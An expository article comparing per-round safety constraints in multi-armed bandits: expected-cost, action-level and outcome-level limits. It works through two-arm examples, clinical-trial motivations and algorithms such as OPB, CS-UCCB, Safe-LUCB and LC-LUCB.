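# Per-round safety limits in bandits: limiting a randomized policy's expected cost or limiting every action taken

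## What a safety limit in each round can apply to

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round, a learner (in practice an algorithm) picks one of several options and observes only that option's result. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine, and the options are called "arms". Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces the field back to work by Thompson in 1933. Researchers have since applied the model to clinical trials, recommendation systems and pricing.

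In many of these uses, an option can do harm as well as good. A drug that relieves a symptom may have side effects, and an app notification that brings one customer back may lead another to switch notifications off. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) use both examples in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* to motivate a bandit in which every choice yields a reward and a cost, and the cost must stay below a threshold in every round.

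Learners often choose actions at random, and a safety limit in each round can then apply to any of three costs. The first is the policy's expected cost, which averages over the actions using the probabilities the learner gave them. The second is the expected cost of the action that was drawn, and the third is the cost that then occurred. Researchers disagree about which of these to limit, and the choice affects both what the learner may do and how much reward it can collect.

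### The model

A run lasts T rounds. Each action a has a mean reward r_a and a mean cost c_a, both between 0 and 1. In round t, the learner chooses a policy π_t, which assigns each action a a probability π_t(a), and draws an action a_t from it. That action produces a reward R_t and a realized cost C_t, which vary randomly around the action's means. The mean cost c_a is what the realized cost would average out to if the learner took action a repeatedly. A policy is mixed if it gives positive probability to more than one action.

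Each round has two sources of randomness, the learner's draw of an action and the noise in the outcome. The learner can eliminate the randomness of the draw by choosing one action with probability 1. It can at most reduce the noise, and only in some settings, by favoring less noisy actions.

Much of the literature uses a richer version, the contextual linear bandit. Before each choice, the learner sees some information, such as a patient's test results. Each action is a vector of numbers, and its mean reward and mean cost are linear functions of that vector. The learner can therefore learn about similar actions by trying one of them, which it can't do with separate arms. The safety limits mean the same thing in both versions.

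Because the learner only sees the outcomes of actions it takes, it has to try some that may turn out badly. Learners usually manage this risk with confidence bounds. After n plays of an arm, the average observed cost is an estimate of the arm's true mean cost, c_a, which very probably lies within some margin of that estimate. In the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues for separate arms, if the learner accepts a 1% chance of error for the bound, the margin is √(2 ln(100)/n), which shrinks from about 0.30 after 100 plays to 0.03 after 10,000. Adding the margin to the estimate gives a pessimistic figure for a cost and an optimistic one for a reward. Optimism about rewards leads the learner to try arms it knows little about, while pessimism about costs makes it hold back from arms whose costs it cannot yet show to be low.

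Pessimism leaves the learner stuck at the start, when it has no data and any untried arm might cost the maximum. If a limit has to hold from the first round on, the learner needs something it can safely do in that round. Most of the work on per-round limits therefore assumes a known safe action, one that the learner knows from the beginning to have a mean cost c_0 below the threshold τ. For a company this might be the strategy it already uses. In a clinical trial it might be a placebo, the example that Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, give for an arm with no reward and no risk. The difference τ − c_0 is the safety gap, and it measures how much room the known safe action leaves for exploration. (The words are not standard. Chen and colleagues use "safety gap" for the amount by which an unsafe arm's mean cost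 exceeds τ.)

Regret measures how much reward the learner loses over T rounds compared with a benchmark, normally the best choice available to someone who knew all the means from the start and obeyed the same safety limit. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A different safety limit usually means a different benchmark, so regret figures from two papers may not be comparable.

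### Three limits

An unsafe action is one whose mean cost exceeds τ. With that, the three limits are as follows.

| Limit | Requirement in every round t | Randomness it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | π_t(1)c_1 + … + π_t(K)c_K ≤ τ, for K arms | The draw of the action and the noise |
| Action-level | c_a ≤ τ for the action a = a_t that the learner draws | The noise only |
| Outcome-level | C_t ≤ τ, either always or with a stated probability | Neither |

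*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) introduced the expected-cost limit as a relaxation of the action-level limit and stated that it applies to the policy, "not the pulled arm". A policy can satisfy it while giving some probability to unsafe actions, as long as lower-cost actions keep the expected cost within the limit.

A limit on every action makes that kind of compensation impossible. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, divide the available actions into a safe set and an unsafe set, and require the learner to choose every action from the safe set. The problem is hard because the boundary between the two sets is unknown.

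The outcome-level limit applies to what happens to the particular patient or customer in that round. If the noise has no upper bound, the cost of almost any action can sometimes exceed τ, so the limit usually requires only that C_t ≤ τ with probability at least 1 − ε. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) adopt a limit of this form in *Safety by Design* because a bound on the mean may not be enough when the chosen action also affects how widely outcomes vary, as a higher dose of a drug can.

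If the policy puts all its probability on one action a, the expected-cost limit and the action-level limit both reduce to c_a ≤ τ. The outcome-level limit does too if that action's cost never varies. Limiting the policy can therefore differ from limiting the action only when the policy randomizes over more than one action.

### A two-arm example

In an example from Chen and colleagues, arm 1 has mean reward 0.5 and mean cost 0, and arm 2 has mean reward 1 and mean cost 1. They don't specify the threshold τ. If τ = 0.1, arm 1 is safe and arm 2 is far over the limit.

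Suppose the learner plays arm 2 with probability p and arm 1 otherwise. The expected cost of this policy is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Its expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5p, which rises with p. The expected-cost limit requires p ≤ 0.1, so the best policy sets p = 0.1 and has an expected reward of 0.55 per round. It plays the unsafe arm in about one round in ten. Under the action-level limit, the learner may not play arm 2 at all, so it must play arm 1 in every round, for an expected reward of 0.5.

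The advantage of mixing is 0.05 a round here and τ/2 for a general threshold. This extra reward comes from using the whole cost allowance, which arm 1 alone leaves untouched. Regret therefore depends on the benchmark. A learner that plays arm 1 for 10,000 rounds has a regret of zero against the best safe arm and 500 against the best policy under the expected-cost limit.

The effect of the outcome-level limit depends on how one reads it. If costs always lie between 0 and 1, arm 1, with mean cost 0, costs 0 every time, and arm 2, with mean cost 1, costs 1 every time. A limit that forbids every cost above 0.1 then rules out arm 2. If the limit instead lets the cost exceed 0.1 with probability at most ε = 0.1, the result depends on which randomness that probability covers. If it includes the draw of the action, the policy with p = 0.1 passes, since its cost exceeds the threshold with probability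 exactly 0.1. If it covers only the noise after the learner has drawn its action, arm 2 fails. The condition that Dragazis and Pacchiano use to enforce their limit applies to the chosen dose itself, so mixing a harmful dose with a harmless one does not make the harmful dose permissible.

With a single cost, mixing actions cannot help a learner that has no safe action, because an average is at most τ only if at least one of the costs in it is at most τ. With several costs and a limit on each, a mixture can be safe even when no single action is. Suppose one arm has mean costs of 0.2 and 0, the other has mean costs of 0 and 0.2, and the threshold for each cost is 0.1. Each arm breaks one limit, but an even mixture has expected costs of 0.1 and 0.1 and meets both. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) treats problems of this sort, where the action-level formulation would leave the learner with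 no action to play.

### "High probability" and "in expectation"

The action-level limit and the expected-cost limit both apply to mean costs, and neither restricts how often a realized cost may exceed the threshold τ. Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) call the action-level limit a "high probability" constraint and the expected-cost limit an "in expectation" constraint. The term "high probability" is easy to misread as meaning that the cost in each round is very likely to stay below τ.

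Both limits are guaranteed only with high probability, because the learner has to infer the unknown mean costs from noisy observations. There is a small chance δ that the observations mislead it, in which case it may mistake an unsafe action for a safe one. The guarantee for the action-level limit is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the learner takes over the whole run has a mean cost of at most τ. For the expected-cost limit, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds at once, every policy that their algorithm counts as safe has an expected cost of at most τ. The two guarantees differ only in whether one averages the cost over the random draw of the action before comparing it with τ.

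Suppose a third arm, arm 3, has a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its mean cost is 0.1, so a learner that plays it in every round satisfies the "high probability" limit at τ = 0.1 with certainty, even though the realized cost is ten times the threshold in about a tenth of the rounds. The earlier mixture, which plays arm 2 with probability 0.1 and arm 1 otherwise, has the same distribution of realized costs, so no one could tell the two apart from the costs alone. Yet arm 3 satisfies the action-level limit and the mixture violates it, while both satisfy the expected-cost limit.

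The two cases differ in when the harm is determined. Once the learner has drawn arm 2, a high cost is certain, and someone who knew the arms and saw the draw could have stepped in. With arm 3, nobody could have known until the cost occurred. The choice between the limits depends largely on whether this difference justifies treating the two cases differently.

Dragazis and Pacchiano do use "high probability" as the newcomer expects, for a statement about the realized cost. They use separate error probabilities, δ for the noise in the cost and δ′ for errors in estimating the mean. Their δ therefore means something different from the δ in the 2024 paper, which shares an author with theirs. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use clearer names. They distinguish an "expected instantaneous" constraint from an "almost surely instantaneous"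 one, where "almost surely" means with probability 1. In their model the cost is a fixed function of the situation and the action, without noise, so the names distinguish only between limiting the average cost over possible actions and limiting the cost of each action that can come up.

### Budgets for the whole run

All of these limits apply in each round, whatever happened earlier. Under a cumulative budget, by contrast, what the learner may still do depends on the costs it has already incurred. In bandits with knapsacks, which Slivkins covers in a chapter, costs add up until a fixed budget runs out. Suppose the two-arm example runs for 1,000 rounds with a total budget of 100. The learner can then play arm 2 in each of the first 100 rounds and arm 1 afterward, the plan that Chen and colleagues describe as optimal under such a budget. Its average reward is 0.55 per round, the same as the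 best mixed policy's, but it breaks the expected-cost limit in every round that it plays arm 2.

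## The case for limiting the policy's expected cost

If every action a learner takes has a mean cost within the threshold, the learner's expected cost is also within the threshold. The expected-cost limit therefore allows everything the action-level limit allows, and the best policy under it earns at least as much as the best safe action. Pacchiano and colleagues start from this difference, arguing that in many problems holding every action to the limit leads to "overly conservative strategies". They describe a limit on the expected cost as a common way to balance performance against safety.

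If the arm with the highest mean reward is safe, the best policy plays that arm alone, and both limits lead to the same reward in the end. Mixing arms increases the reward when an arm with a higher mean reward than the safe arms has a mean cost above τ, and the safe arms leave part of the cost allowance unused. For example, a company that can tolerate losing 10% of its app's users to notification fatigue has unused allowance if its current strategy loses 5%.

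Higher reward alone is a weak argument for limiting only the expected cost, since removing the limit would increase reward even more. Supporters also need to explain why a policy with a low expected cost should count as safe when some of its actions don't.

### The risk before the draw

The case for limiting expected cost is strongest when the cost marks a harmful event, so that C_t is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The mean cost c_a is then the probability of the event under action a, and the policy's expected cost is the probability of the event before the learner draws an action. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, use the example of a clinical trial that adapts as results come in. The action is a patient's dose, and the cost is 1 if the patient has an adverse event. Before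 assigning the dose, the investigators must ensure that the patient's risk under the trial's randomized rule is at most τ.

Before a treatment is drawn at random, each patient in such a trial faces a risk of harm of at most τ. Someone who judges by that risk alone has no reason to accept a drug that harms one patient in ten but refuse a random choice of treatment with the same overall risk, even though the trial's staff could still step in after the draw.

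The expected-cost limit also protects each patient separately. With τ = 0.1, it keeps every patient's risk at or below 10%, whereas a budget for the whole run would let a trial cause all of its permitted harm to the first patients.

This reasoning is weaker when costs vary in severity. An expected cost of 0.1 may then mean a mild harm that is certain or a 10% chance of a severe one, and the limit does not distinguish between them. It also does not guarantee that the action drawn will be safe. As Hu and colleagues write, "An individual sampled action or realized cost can exceed" τ, because the guarantee applies to the distribution that the learner chose before the draw.

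### Averaging over patients

Hu and colleagues require the limit on expected cost to hold at every context, where a context is what the learner sees before it chooses an action. The expected cost is therefore an average over the policy's possible actions for a given patient. Suppose the limit applied instead to the average over all patients in a trial, half of them old and half young, and the policy gave the old a risk of 0.18 and the young a risk of 0.02. The average would be 0.1, so the policy would meet a limit of τ = 0.1, although every old patient would face nearly twice that risk.

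One argument for treating the two averages differently is that investigators know the patient's age when they set the probabilities, but not which dose will be drawn. They can therefore foresee that the old patient's risk is too high. On this view, the limit should apply to the risk given everything known at that point.

The protection is therefore limited by what the context records. If some patients have a heart condition that the trial doesn't record, the mean cost of a dose already averages over patients with and without it, and those who have it may face a risk well above τ.

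### Trying an arm whose cost is unknown

The expected-cost limit also allows a learner to find out about new arms. With separate arms, playing the known safe arm gives no information about the others, so a learner that may play only arms it can show to be safe never tries a new one. Under the expected-cost limit, the learner can play a new arm with a small probability because the safe arm's low cost offsets the risk.

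Suppose that the safe arm has a mean cost of c_0 = 0.05, the threshold is τ = 0.1, and the learner has never played the new arm. Costs lie between 0 and 1, so the new arm's mean cost is 1 at worst. If the learner plays it with probability w and the safe arm otherwise, the expected cost is at most w + (1 − w)c_0. Setting this equal to τ gives

w = (τ − c_0)/(1 − c_0) = 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053.

The learner can therefore play the new arm in about one round in 19 from the start, however high its cost.

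Once the learner has some data, it can replace the worst-case cost of 1 with V, its pessimistic estimate of the new arm's cost. The permitted probability of playing the new arm then becomes (τ − c_0)/(V − c_0). Suppose the new arm has a true mean cost of 0.3 and a mean reward of 0.9, while the safe arm has a reward of 0.5. The table below uses the confidence margin for a 1% chance of error and assumes, for simplicity, that the observed average equals the true mean.

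| Plays of the new arm | Pessimistic cost V | Largest permitted probability | Expected reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.053 | 0.521 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.536 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.558 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.571 |
| True cost known | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.580 |

At the starting probability, the first 100 plays of the new arm take about 1,900 rounds. The arm is unsafe throughout, but even after learning this, the learner plays it more often as data accumulate. This is because the arm's cost turns out to be lower than the worst case, and the best policy plays it with probability 0.2.

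A small safety gap slows exploration. If the safe arm's cost were 0.09 instead of 0.05, the starting probability would fall to 0.011, or one round in 91. All untried arms must also share the same allowance. With ten untried arms and the original gap, playing each once takes about 190 rounds on average.

### How OPB chooses its policy

Pacchiano and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for separate arms in 2020, the Optimistic-Pessimistic Bandit (OPB), and improved its analysis in 2024. For each arm a, OPB keeps the average observed reward and the average observed cost. After n plays, both averages get a margin based on the width

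β_a = √(2 ln(1/δ′)/n),

where δ′ is a small error probability. The optimistic reward U_a is the average reward plus α_r β_a, and the pessimistic cost V_a is the average cost plus α_c β_a. The multipliers α_r and α_c are constants of at least 1, and OPB sets α_c = 1. In each round, it looks for the probabilities π(1), …, π(K) that maximize

π(1)U_1 + … + π(K)U_K

subject to

π(1)V_1 + … + π(K)V_K ≤ τ.

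The learner then draws an arm from this policy, observes the reward and cost, and updates its estimates. For the known safe arm, it uses the known cost c_0 instead of a pessimistic estimate, as the proof requires. Otherwise the safe arm could look too costly in the first rounds, leaving no permitted policy.

The policy is safe if every V_a is at least as large as the true mean cost c_a, because its true expected cost is then no larger than its pessimistic cost, which is at most τ. OPB sets δ′ to δ/(4KT) so that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

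In each round, OPB solves a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximize and the limits are linear in the unknown probabilities. This program always has a solution that uses at most two arms. We can see why by drawing each arm as a point, with its pessimistic cost V_a on the horizontal axis and its optimistic reward U_a on the vertical axis. Mixing two arms gives the points on the line segment between them, and mixing all of the arms fills in the polygon around them. The solution is the highest point of this polygon that lies no further right than τ. That point is either at a corner, which is a single arm, or on an edge, which joins two arms.

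Pacchiano and colleagues prove the same result by putting a price λ on cost. At the right price, the best policy gives positive probability only to arms with the highest value of U_a − λV_a. If the limit isn't binding, the price is zero and one of these arms is enough. If it is binding, the learner needs at most one arm with V_a below τ and one with V_a above it, mixed so that the pessimistic cost comes to exactly τ. When arm i is the cheaper and arm j the costlier of the two, the probabilities are

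π(j) = (τ − V_i)/(V_j − V_i) and π(i) = (V_j − τ)/(V_j − V_i).

With V_i = c_0 and V_j = 1, the formula for π(j) gives the exploration probability of 0.053 from before. (Pacchiano and colleagues state the two probabilities correctly and then swap them in the proof that follows.)

OPB therefore needs no general-purpose solver. It can check every single arm and every pair of arms, and keep the best permitted policy. With 20 arms, there are 20 single arms and 190 pairs to check. With m limits instead of one, some solution uses at most m + 1 arms. The m limits and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 give the linear program m + 1 constraints, not counting the requirement that no probability be negative. If a linear program of this kind has a solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints, again not counting nonnegativity.

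The published algorithm has a gap in how it handles arms that have not been played. Pacchiano and colleagues set the width β_a to zero at the start, and their appendix gives no other rule. Taken literally, this leaves no margin for uncertainty about the arms the learner knows least about. If the estimates also start at zero, an untried arm appears to have no cost and no reward, so a learner whose safe arm earns any reward would never try it. If the reward estimate started high instead, the learner could put all its probability on an arm whose true mean cost is 1. The regret proof seems to assume that each arm has been played at least once, since it sums the widths from n = 1.

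If costs are known not to exceed 1, the learner can fix this by setting V_a = 1 for an untried arm and giving it a large reward bonus. Capping V_a at 1 also helps after the first few plays, when the widths are still large. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the width after one play is about 5.6. Without the cap, the learner in the earlier example could then play the new arm with a probability of less than 0.01, compared with 0.053 with the cap.

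### Why the reward bonus has to be larger

In a bandit without a cost limit, a multiplier of α_r = 1 is enough. The learner picks the option with the highest optimistic reward estimate, which is at least the true reward of the best option. If the chosen option is worse than the best one, its estimate must have been too high, and playing it again corrects the estimate.

This argument can fail when there is a cost limit. The best policy under the true costs, π*, may exceed the limit under the pessimistic costs, so OPB can't choose it. The remaining policies might all have optimistic rewards below the true reward of π*. The learner could then keep choosing one of them and never collect the data that would show that π* satisfies the limit.

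OPB avoids this by making the reward bonus large enough to compensate for the reward lost to pessimism. To work out how large, let B be the average of the widths β_a under π*, counting the safe arm's width as zero. An arm's pessimistic cost exceeds its true mean cost by at most 2β_a, with one β_a from the estimation error and the other from the added margin. The pessimistic cost of π* is therefore at most τ + 2B.

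Now mix π* with the safe arm, following π* with probability γ and playing the safe arm otherwise. The largest γ that keeps the pessimistic cost of this mixture within τ satisfies

γ ≥ (τ − c_0)/(τ − c_0 + 2B).

OPB could choose this mixture, so the policy it does choose has at least the same optimistic reward. Let Δ be the extra reward that π* earns over the safe arm. The mixture's true reward falls short of that of π* by (1 − γ)Δ, while the bonus raises its optimistic reward above its true reward by at least γ(α_r − 1)B. The bonus makes up for the shortfall if

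(α_r − 1)B ≥ Δ(1 − γ)/γ.

The bound on γ implies that (1 − γ)/γ is at most 2B/(τ − c_0). Substituting this into the condition cancels B, so α_r ≥ 1 + 2Δ/(τ − c_0) is enough. One constant works in every round because the shortfall and the bonus both shrink as the learner becomes more certain.

The learner doesn't know Δ. It does know that rewards are at most 1, so Δ can't exceed 1 − r_0, where r_0 is the mean reward of the known safe action. This gives the multiplier that OPB uses:

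α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0).

In the example with r_0 = 0.5 and a safety gap of 0.05, the multiplier is 21. The best policy there earns only 0.08 more than the safe arm, and a learner given that figure in advance could use a multiplier of 4.2. The first version of OPB, from 2020, left out the factor 1 − r_0 and used 1 + 2/(τ − c_0), which would have given 41 whatever the safe arm's reward.

### How much reward OPB loses

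The benchmark for OPB's regret is the best policy under the expected-cost limit, including mixed policies. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T rounds is at most

α_r × (2√(2KT ln(4KT/δ)) + 4√(T ln(2/δ) ln(4KT/δ))).

Apart from logarithms and constants, this grows as (1 + (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0))√(KT). The square root comes from adding up the widths. An arm's width after n plays is proportional to 1/√n, so its widths over N plays have a sum proportional to √N. The sum over all K arms is largest when each gets T/K plays, which gives √(KT). The multiplier α_r scales up this sum, so the larger bonus increases the regret. A lower bound by the same authors shows that some dependence on the safety gap is unavoidable.

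The bound is more informative about how fast the lost reward grows than about how much is lost in a run of ordinary length. With two arms, δ = 0.01 and a multiplier of 21, it falls below 0.5 per round only after about 7 million rounds. The safe arm in the example earns 0.5 and no reward exceeds 1, so a learner that always played the safe arm would lose at most 0.5 per round. OPB may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for shorter runs.

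Pacchiano and colleagues also simulated random problems with 5, 10 and 20 arms and thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with ten problems for each combination. The safe arm had zero cost and zero reward, and regret grew as the safety gap shrank. Another experiment used four arms with mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. OPB stayed within the limit and approached the best possible reward. But the arm with the highest reward had a mean cost of 0.2 and was safe at every threshold they tried, so the best policy played only that arm. The experiment supports the claim that mixing helps a learner find a good safe arm, but it can't show whether mixing earns more than playing only safe arms.

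The learner needs to know which arm is safe, but it can estimate that arm's reward and cost. In the version of OPB for this case, it first plays the safe arm for up to

32 ln(2T/δ) × max(1/(τ − c_0)², 1/(1 − r_0)²)

rounds. For a million rounds, δ = 0.01 and the same gap of 0.05, that is up to about 245,000 rounds, almost a quarter of the run, before the learner tries anything else.

### Linear costs

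Separate arms are a poor model when actions are similar, such as different doses of a drug. For such cases, Pacchiano and colleagues designed the Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit (OPLB), an algorithm for the contextual linear bandit, where a vector of d numbers describes each action. The available actions may change from round to round but must always include the known safe action.

OPLB estimates the two linear functions by regularized least squares. It surrounds each estimate with an ellipsoid that very probably contains the true function. A policy's pessimistic cost is its highest expected cost under any function in the cost ellipsoid, and its optimistic reward is its highest expected reward under any function in the reward ellipsoid. The learner already knows the safe action's cost, so it only has to estimate the cost in directions perpendicular to that action's vector. Like OPB,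 OPLB uses the larger reward bonus and chooses the permitted policy with the highest optimistic reward.

In a linear model, a policy's expected cost depends only on the average of its action vectors. If the cost is proportional to the dose, randomly giving 0 mg or 10 mg with equal probability has the same expected cost as giving 5 mg. The learner can therefore use this policy even if no 5 mg tablet exists, although each patient still receives either nothing or 10 mg. This is why OPLB works with any set of actions, whereas the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues for the action-level limit needs the intermediate doses to be available.

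Pacchiano and colleagues prove a regret bound of order (1 + (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0))d√T for OPLB. If K separate arms are treated as a linear problem with d = K, this bound grows with K, while OPB's bound grows with √K. For 100 arms, OPB's bound is ten times smaller.

The looser limit on expected cost can be harder to implement when costs are linear. OPB solves a small linear program, but the corresponding problem for OPLB can be intractable, even for some action sets on which the algorithm for the action-level limit runs efficiently.

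### Nonlinear costs and CS-UCCB

Doubling a dose may more than double the risk, so a linear cost function is often unrealistic. In their 2024 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues extended the method to nonlinear functions, with a regret bound that depends on the eluder dimension. This number is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which a function that fits the earlier inputs can still be wrong about each new one, and it can be very large.

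Hu and colleagues propose CS-UCCB (for "confidence set" and "upper counterfactual confidence bounds"), an algorithm whose bound does not contain the eluder dimension. In each round, it fits a reward function and a cost function to all past data. It keeps every candidate cost function whose predictions on those data are close enough to the fitted cost function's predictions. CS-UCCB permits a distribution over actions if none of these candidates gives it an expected cost above τ for the current patient.

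Among the permitted distributions, CS-UCCB maximizes the sum of the fitted reward and two bonuses. One bonus favors actions that the learner has rarely chosen for patients like the current one. The same context may never come up twice, so the learner can't count past plays. Instead, it applies each of its earlier decision rules to the current patient and adds up the probabilities they would have given each action. The other bonus favors actions whose predicted costs differ among the remaining cost functions, and it compensates for pessimism as OPB's larger reward bonus does. Its multiplier is 1/(τ − c_0), which is 20 for a safety gap of 0.05. The multiplier has no factor 1 − r_0 because CS-UCCB doesn't require the safe action's reward as an input.

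Hu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy meets the limit for every context in every round. They also prove that, for a finite set of actions, regret relative to the best policy that meets the limit for every context grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The learner explores from the first round by mixing an uncertain action with the safe one.

These results assume that the contexts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the possible reward and cost functions are not too varied, and that any average of two possible cost functions is itself a possible cost function. The assumptions about costs already keep the eluder dimension of the cost functions small, so most of the improvement over the 2024 bound comes from the reward side. The paper's comparison with earlier methods includes another 2025 algorithm, by Deb and colleagues, which limits cumulative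 performance relative to a baseline but does not limit the expected cost of each round.

For medical uses, the most demanding assumption may be that the safe action has the same known cost c_0 in every context. In a trial, the conservative treatment would need to carry the same known risk for frail and healthy patients. If its risk for a frail patient were above τ, the learner would have no known safe option for that patient, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

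## The case for limiting every action taken

A trial can meet the expected-cost limit while giving some patients a dose that its investigators know is too harmful. Chen and colleagues argue that alternating between an ineffective placebo and an effective but harmful dose does no good, because a trial must benefit each patient while keeping that patient's risk low.

Suppose the threshold is τ = 0.1, the placebo has a mean cost of 0, and the harmful dose has a mean cost of 0.2. A policy that gives each with probability one half has an expected cost of 0.1, but no patient gets an effective treatment at the permitted risk of 10%. Half get the placebo, which does nothing for them, and the other half bear twice that risk.

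Supporters of the expected-cost limit can reply that all of these patients faced the same risk before the draw. But one argument for applying that limit in every context, as Hu and colleagues do, is that investigators should act on what they know about a patient, such as age. After the draw, they also know the dose and can still act on it. By the same argument, the limit should then apply again to the risk given that dose, which makes it a limit on every action.

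A supporter of the expected-cost limit might answer that the investigators' real decision was which probabilities to use, and that canceling unwelcome draws would ruin the randomization. This is a good answer while the investigators still need to learn about the harmful dose, but a much weaker one once the data have established how harmful it is. The best policy under the limit may then keep giving that dose for the rest of the run, and the only remaining reason to do so is that it raises the average reward.

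Outside medicine, the risk before an action is drawn may not belong to anyone. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* uses the example of a power system whose operator influences customers' demand and must keep the grid within its operating limits in every round. If a random half of the operator's actions overload a line, the other half do not protect it.

### Algorithms that keep every action safe

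If every action must stay within the limit, a learner can improve only if safe actions give it information about the others. Separate arms don't provide that information, so the algorithms for this strict limit use linear models. In these models, an action a has mean reward θ·a and mean cost μ·a, and the learner doesn't know the vectors θ and μ.

Like OPLB, these algorithms surround their estimate of the cost function with an ellipsoid. They play only actions whose mean cost is at most τ under every function in the ellipsoid. At first, few actions pass this test, and the best safe action may not be one of them. A learner that simply picks the most promising permitted action can get stuck, because it may never collect the data that would enlarge the permitted set. The algorithms differ mainly in how they avoid getting stuck.

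In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, the learner never observes costs. An action's cost depends on the same unknown vector as its reward, through a matrix that the learner knows. The available actions form a convex set around the zero vector, which has no cost. The paper's algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases. In the first, it plays random actions from a small region around zero, where the limit would hold for any unknown vector up to a known length. In the second, it plays the permitted action with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

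The required length of the first phase depends on the slack, the amount by which the best safe action's mean cost falls below τ. If the slack is positive and known, a phase whose length grows roughly as log T is enough to bring the best safe action into the permitted set. Regret relative to that action then grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the slack makes the required phase about four times as long.

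If the slack is zero or unknown, the learner has to choose how long to explore at the start. An exploration phase of T′ rounds adds regret proportional to T′. The uncertainty that remains adds about 1/√T′ in each later round, or about T/√T′ in total. The two are equal when T′ = T^(2/3), so total regret also grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

The faster rate applies only to problems in which the limit doesn't change the best action. If the best safe action had slack and a better action existed, a small step towards the better one would increase the reward and stay within the limit, so the original action would not be the best safe one. Therefore, whenever the limit excludes a better action, the slack is zero and Safe-LUCB has the slower guarantee.

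In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) obtained the √T rate without any condition on the slack. In their model, the learner observes a noisy cost after every action, and the cost has its own unknown vector. Thompson sampling adds random noise to the reward estimate and plays the action that looks best under the noisy estimate. Their algorithm, Safe-LTS, does the same but considers only permitted actions.

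The noise must be larger than usual by a factor of 1 + 2LS/τ, where L is the greatest length of an action vector and S is the greatest length of the unknown vectors. The learner may not yet be allowed to play the best safe action, but it can play a scaled-down copy. The copy's reward is lower, so the noise must sometimes exaggerate rewards enough for the copy to look at least as good as the best safe action really is. Moradipari and colleagues prove that in each round, Safe-LTS has at least a fixed probability of choosing an action that looks this good. This gives a regret of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of entries in an action vector.

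A learner can randomize under the action-level limit as long as every action it might draw is safe. Safe-LTS, for example, makes random choices and satisfies this limit.

Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require each action's mean reward to stay above a floor b. The learner knows a baseline action whose mean reward is at least b_0, which is higher than b, and the difference b_0 − b is the safety gap. They have clinical trials in mind, where an action is a combination of treatments and the baseline is the best combination known so far. They quote a 2015 review which found that nobody had yet used a bandit algorithm in an actual trial, and suggest that a guarantee for every round might help change this.

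Their algorithm, SEGE, explores by playing the blended action (1 − ρ)a_s + ρu, where a_s is an action it considers safe and u is a random one. Each patient gets both treatments in these proportions, whereas a mixed policy would give some patients only the first and others only the second. In their simulation, the baseline reward was 2.24 and the floor was 80% of that, which allowed a share ρ of 0.224 for the random action. When SEGE has explored enough and can show that the action that looks best meets the floor, it switches to that action.

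Regret grows at most as √T log T. SEGE stayed above the floor in all 250 simulated runs, while an algorithm that limited only cumulative reward fell below it early on. SEGE's regret grew faster at first because of its stricter guarantee. A floor on reward is a mild safety limit, though, since the action with the highest reward always meets it. The floor restricts exploration but still lets the learner settle on that action, whereas a limit on a separate cost can rule it out permanently.

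### How LC-LUCB moves outward

Pacchiano and colleagues designed an algorithm called Linear Constraint Linear UCB (LC-LUCB), where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". It needs neither a separate exploration phase nor added noise. The available actions may change from round to round, but they must always include the known safe action a_0 and form a star-convex set around it, meaning that the set contains the whole line segment from a_0 to each of its members. Any convex set that contains a_0 qualifies, as does a set of line segments that meet at a_0.

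In each round, LC-LUCB first finds the actions whose pessimistic cost is at most τ. The known safe action always passes this test because its cost is also known. LC-LUCB then plays the permitted action with the highest optimistic reward, using the same large multiplier as OPB. As the cost estimates improve, more actions pass the test.

The two arms of the OPB example could be a standard treatment and a new one, whose mean cost of 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.1. If doctors can blend the two, and costs and rewards are linear in the share w of the new treatment, a blend has a mean cost of 0.05 + 0.25w and a mean reward of 0.5 + 0.4w. The best safe blend has w = 0.2 and earns 0.58, the same as the best mixed policy. But the blend gives every patient a 10% risk, whereas the mixed policy gives one patient in five a 30% risk and the others a 5% risk.

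At the start, when the only known limit on costs is that they can't exceed 1, the largest share of the new treatment that LC-LUCB can put in the blend and still guarantee safety is about 0.053. OPB first plays the new treatment with the same probability, because both algorithms set these amounts by using up the safety gap of the known safe action.

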